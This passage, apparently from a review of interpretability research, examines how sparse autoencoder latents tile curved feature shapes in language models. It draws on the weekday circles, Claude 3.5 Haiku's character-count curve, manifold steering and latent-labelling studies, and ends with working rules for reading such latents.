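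In the allocation model, the total loss falls as N^(−α) or N^(−β), whichever is slower, so the measured exponent should equal the smaller of α and β. In the three layers of the smaller Gemma model with the most dictionary sizes, the exponent was between 0.12 and 0.23, or about 0.4 when Zaher and colleagues allowed for a floor, an error that more latents can't remove. If the allocation model holds, both α and β are at least 0.12 in those layers, which conflicts with the negative α from firing rates and with a β of 0.05. The comparison is rough, because Zaher and colleagues hold the number of active latents fixed and measure only reconstruction error, whereas the loss in the allocation model includes a sparsity penalty. It also can't identify the regime, since the measured exponent could be either α or β.

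The study is also limited because most layers have only two dictionary sizes, and Gemma Scope's larger dictionaries had too little training for their size. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the SAEs with a million latents received about a quarter of the training they needed. Any error floor in the Gemma results is therefore uncertain. An earlier abstract of *The Geometric Wall* described the floor as error that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold "must leave behind". The revised version claims only that the error shrinks slowly over the dictionary sizes people can train.

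The main difficulty in counting features is that Zaher and colleagues measure the geometry of all the activations in a layer together. They found an intrinsic dimension between about 15 and 26 in the layers with the most dictionary sizes, but twenty straight features of varying strength would also give twenty dimensions if they were active together. Their curvature measure is similarly ambiguous. It compares how well a flat subspace fits a point's 30 nearest neighbours and its 200 nearest, and the fit can worsen because the shape bends or because the larger group includes tokens with different active features. A layer could therefore be hard to reconstruct because its SAE tiles a few curved shapes or because it contains many straight features. Telling these apart would require counting the latents that represent each feature, which Zaher and colleagues did not do.

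## Apply the test to a language model and interpret its latents

An experimenter can count the latents that represent one feature in a language model by varying that feature's value in the text. Usually, the experimenter writes a sentence with a blank, fills the blank with many values of a known quantity, and records the model's activations at one layer. Any SAE already trained on that layer can be tested this way. The test is semi-synthetic because the experimenter chooses the variable, as with planted data, but the feature's shape and the rest of the activation come from the model.

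### Sentences with a blank

Bhalla and colleagues ran such a test on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. One of their templates was "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", which they filled with 150 temperatures. Another was "The date is {year}", with 199 years. The test has three steps:

1. Run every sentence through the model and keep the activation vector of the last token.
2. Apply PCA to these vectors to see what shape they form.
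3. Run the vectors through the SAE, plot each latent's activation against the value in the blank, and compute restricted R², the share of the variance that a limited number of latents reconstructs.

The last token of the temperature sentence is always "outside", so any difference in its activation between sentences must come from the number earlier in the sentence. The year sentence doesn't isolate this effect as well because it ends with the year itself. Llama 3 models split long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, so 1987 becomes "198" and "7", and the recorded activation is from the token "7".

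The other templates covered ages, days of the week, geographical coordinates and colours given as hex codes. For formality, sentence length and political bias, Bhalla and colleagues used collections of different texts, in which the topic changes along with the variable. The template for days also varies more than one thing. Its 420 sentences name a time as well as a day, so the activations probably contain both.

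They trained SAEs of five types (L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. Of the 25 SAEs they list, 16 explained more than 85% of the variance in new activations, and they analysed only those.

### Many latents for each variable

No variable had its own compact group of latents. Restricted R² rose as Bhalla and colleagues allowed more latents, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions each shape spans. They take this as evidence of dilution, in which many partly redundant latents together represent one shape.

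The late plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. The score selects latents by direction alone, so even a captured shape may need many more latents than it has dimensions. The recorded activations also have to serve as the target, and they include everything else that differs between the sentences. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the curve over all variables and SAE types, so it can't show whether a line such as temperature needs fewer latents than a circle. A useful control would be a template filled with unordered categories, such as dog breeds. If its plateau came just as late, a late plateau would be little evidence about curved shapes.

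The tuning curves, in which Bhalla and colleagues plotted each SAE's ten main latents against the year, are more direct. Each latent responded to part of the range of years, and the curves overlapped. In most SAEs, some latents followed the year's final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues treat this as tiling of a single shape, a helix. There are two other explanations for the digit latents. The latents may respond partly to the last token, which is the digit. A template that ends with the same word after every year, as the temperature sentence does, would remove this explanation. The SAE may also have separated two simpler features, the decade and the digit. When the years include every digit of every decade, knowing the decade reveals nothing about the digit. If the model also stores the two in separate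 subspaces, the separability test of Engels and colleagues would count them as two features.

### A smooth curve is not enough

A smooth PCA plot shows that similar values have similar activations, and little more than that is needed to produce a curve. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, illustrate this with an artificial set of 150 vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. When they kept only the five dimensions that best preserve these similarities, the vectors formed a rippling loop. A curve could therefore be a side effect of neighbouring values having similar activations, and the model may not use its bends.

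Finding a shape in a language model doesn't establish that the model uses it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but doesn't use them successfully for calendar arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues asked it which day or month comes a given time after another, it got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, while random guessing would get about 7 and 12. GPT-2 may use the circles for something else. Engels and colleagues also mention earlier work that found a U-shape in GPT-2 for the numbers from 0 to 100, which turned out to have no causal role.

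To find out whether a model uses a shape, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Bhalla and colleagues did this with several of their variables. For temperature, they started from a sentence near the middle of the range, moved its activation step by step through the average activations of neighbouring temperature bands, and let the model continue after ", which is". The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly.

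### Interventions on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues tested circles more strictly in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can do some calendar arithmetic. A typical prompt was "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly.

They first looked for a circle in the activation of the word "Monday". They reduced the activations to five dimensions with PCA and fitted a linear map from these to an ideal circle with one point per day. Then they replaced the circle's value for Monday with the value for another day, such as Friday, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. This left the plane as the only part of that activation that carried information about the day.

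In early layers, the change shifted the models' answers towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. It usually worked better than replacing all five PCA dimensions, perhaps because that left the old day in the rest of the activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

Interventions in the weekday plane that they had found by clustering SAE latents also succeeded. They scored each intervention by subtracting the new answer's logit (its value before conversion to a probability) from the original answer's, so a negative score means success. In layer 8 of Mistral, the directly fitted circle scored −2.58 and the circle in the SAE's plane scored −2.01. When they applied both layer 8 circles to layer 6, the fitted circle failed, scoring 0.03, but the SAE circle still scored −2.32. Clustering the latents thus located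 a plane that the model uses, and did so more robustly than fitting a circle to the known days.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, with radii from 0 to 2. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle, which fits the idea that angle encodes the day and radius encodes its intensity. But the plane would divide into much the same wedges if the model had seven separate day directions and the strongest one decided the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses the plane, but leaves open whether it uses a continuous circle.

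The evidence for continuity comes from a different test. In layer 30 of Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" lay slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, as they would in a continuous representation of time. However, Engels and colleagues only plotted these points and did not test whether the model's answers depend on the small shifts.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

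In the most detailed study of a tiled shape, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with lines of fixed width. Some ordinary documents have this format. To predict where a line ends, the model has to track how many characters the line already has and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, using line widths from 15 to 150 characters, so they knew the character count at every token.

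The experiment used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Ten of these responded to the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one was active at counts of roughly 35 to 55, and another at 45 to 65. The ranges widened as the counts grew, and for most counts, two or three of the ten latents were active.

They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of their variance. The ten latents alone reconstructed this curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's own direction. The tuning curves show that the latents tile the curve rather than form a compact basis, even though ten is fewer than the twelve half-axes needed to capture a centred shape in six dimensions. The tiling looks closer to shattering than to dilution because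 fewer latents are active at any count than the curve has dimensions.

A linear probe alone would have missed the curve. The probe, which predicts the count from a single direction, reached an R² of 0.985. A line would give a fit that good, but so would a curve that keeps advancing in one direction as it twists.

Gurnee and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses the curve. When they removed the curve's subspace from one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. Then they took a sentence whose last word ended at character 42, subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed only the subspace's six dimensions.

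The curve also explains part of the computation. An attention head moves information from one token to another, and a comparison of vectors determines which tokens it draws from. The model has a second curve for the width of the line of text. Some heads rotate one curve against the other so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a width slightly above 45. A match indicates that the line of text is nearly full. This comparison needs more than one dimension. If both quantities lay on straight lines, comparing them would only multiply the two numbers, and the product does not peak where they are nearly equal.

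### Latents, curves or atoms

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same object. One can describe the count as the activity of ten latents or as a position on a curve, and the attention heads' computation as many interactions between latents or as one rotation. They prefer the curve when it is known, because the description in terms of latents carries what they call a "complexity tax". They also report that they first tried to find the mechanism without a dictionary and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

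Bhalla and colleagues go further, as does Goodfire, the company where most of them work. They hold that the geometric object should be the unit of interpretation, and that a latent on a tiled shape has geometric meaning only as part of its group. They still consider SAEs useful for people who know this limit, and they use groups of latents to search for shapes.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) takes a different position. It assumes that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as in the original superposition hypothesis, and proves that this decomposition is unique under certain conditions. The theory predicts that as dictionaries grow, they find more directions from the same set, starting with the most common. The latents of a large enough SAE would then be the right units.

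The positions predict different results for paths between two values. If the curve is the unit, moving an activation along it should produce the intermediate values in order, while moving it straight through the interior should produce something unnatural. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on Bhalla and colleagues' study, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Then they moved activations from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

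Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any single day or month. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those that the model gives without interference:

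| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage follows from how they built the curve. It passes through the average for every value, so a path along it from Tuesday to Friday has to pass through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday. To avoid this, they also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a smooth sequence of outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and found that these lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² between the path they found and the activation curve was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. They searched only the 32 dimensions in which natural activations vary most, which limits how far from the curve a solution could lie.

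These results count against treating the straight line between two values as a meaningful path, but they don't decide between a curve and a group of latents that each cover part of it. Fading four day latents in and out in order could also move the representation from Tuesday to Friday. A demanding test of the discrete description would be to set the ten character-count latents to their usual pattern for a new count. The description would pass if this changed the line breaks as much as moving along the curve does. If moving along the curve worked clearly better, the curve would contain something that the latents miss.

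### A label that fits part of the variable

Interpreting Llama's temperature latents one at a time can hide the variable they share. Goodfire's labels for two of them are "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". These labels describe the texts on which each latent fires, but they don't show that both latents belong to one variable or that other latents cover the temperatures in between.

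This matters most when the latent is inactive. A cold-weather latent may be inactive on text that mentions a mild temperature, so anyone who used it to detect mentions of temperature would miss most of the range. A latent that followed the final digit of the year would mislead in another way. Its strongest examples would come from 1974, 1984 and 1994, and a reader who saw only a few of them might think it represented a historical period.

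Labels can also fail locally. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell them apart by looking through examples. The differences became clear only when they ran the latents on text with controlled line widths. Three latents were active at about 20 to 45 characters, but one fired at all line widths, another fired more on wide lines, and the third fired more near the end of the line.

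These are examples, and nobody has measured how often a label misses the variable behind it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the problem explains much of why automated labelling is difficult, but they didn't compare labels for tiled and untiled features.

### Steering with one latent

People often steer a model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. On a tiled circle, the result depends on where the activation starts. Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1, one latent points at Tuesday, and the current activation represents Friday, 154 degrees away. Adding the latent at strength 1 moves the activation halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, at 0.45 of the normal radius. Adding it at strength 2 moves the activation to within 22 degrees of Tuesday, but 18% too far from the centre. If the activation already represented Tuesday, adding the latent at strength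 2 would triple its radius.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such departures from the shape explain why steering with single latents often works poorly. The argument is geometrically sound, but they didn't test it. Their interventions moved between the averages of neighbouring values rather than along a latent's direction. Wurgaft and colleagues' straight paths also ran between averages, as did those in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). In the latter study, the straight paths pushed the model's next-token predictions far from the intended distribution, while paths along a fitted curve kept them closer.

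Straight steps can work well in one experiment and badly in another because the distance between the two values differs. The midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days lies at 90% of the radius from the circle's centre, compared with 22% for a line from Tuesday to Friday. Bhalla and colleagues took many short steps, so their path stayed close to the curve.

### Another dictionary, another set of tiles

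Another training run might place the tiles on a shape differently. To check for this, Bhalla and colleagues compared pairs of their SAEs using optimal transport, which finds the best overall match between two sets. The decoder directions matched weakly. The latents' activations on random text agreed slightly better, but without a clear correspondence. Agreement was strong when they compared only the sentences for one variable. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry but not the individual latents.

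The strong agreement is partly expected, because SAEs that reconstruct the same activations well must all preserve the differences between those activations, however they divide them among latents. A few hundred similar sentences also involve far fewer latents than random text, which makes a good match easier to find. The weak agreement is also hard to attribute to tiling, because the SAEs differed in type as well as random seed.

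Character counts are a clear counterexample. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening, and they call the division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor. The curve has an end there, while an evenly filled circle has no special point. They add that the larger dictionaries didn't divide this curve more finely, although one might fear that they would, given the theory that common shapes absorb most new latents.

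Peng and colleagues also found considerable stability in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Between SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched.

Peng and colleagues counted two latents as a match when their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. This threshold wouldn't detect a rotated tiling. If two SAEs each covered a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, every latent would have a partner within 22.5 degrees, whatever the rotation. But they also used a stricter rule, which accepts a pair only if neither latent has any other candidate. Each of the eight tiles would have two candidates, so the rule would reject them all. Under this rule, the share of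 matches between collections hardly fell, to 25–57%. Most of the matching latents therefore don't look like tiles on a finely divided circle. The test doesn't show what the remaining latents are, and many of them could be tiles.

| Claim about a latent on a tiled shape | Evidence so far | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Its label can be right locally and miss the variable | Individual cases, such as the temperature latents | How often labels miss the variable, for tiled and untiled features |
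| Steering with it can push the activation off the shape | A geometric argument, and tests of straight paths between averages | Steering with the latents' own decoder directions |
| Another training run may divide the shape differently | Weak agreement between SAEs of different types, but stable ranges for character counts | Tuning curves from SAEs that differ only in random seed |

### Reading a latent that may be a tile

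The experiments suggest some working rules for a latent whose examples have a quantity in common, such as a date, a size or a position:

- Write a template that varies the quantity and plot the latent's tuning curve over the whole range. End the template with the same word every time, and repeat the test with a second template, because the first may have introduced a pattern of its own.
- Look for other latents that respond elsewhere in the range. Label the latent with both the variable and its part of the range ("temperature, cold end"), and don't read its silence as the absence of the variable.
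- Include an unordered control, and check whether intermediate values fall between their neighbours.
- To change the value, subtract the average activation for the current value and add the average for the new one, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Adding one latent's direction leaves the old value in place.
- Compare the effect with that of changing a random subspace of the same size, and check that unrelated predictions stay the same. Without an effect on the output, the shape is only a description of the activations.
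- Repeat the analysis with another SAE before relying on the exact boundaries of a latent's range.

A template can test only a variable that someone has thought of. Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes for the wrong quantities, including a mixture of the current position and the line width, and found the right quantities by following individual latents.
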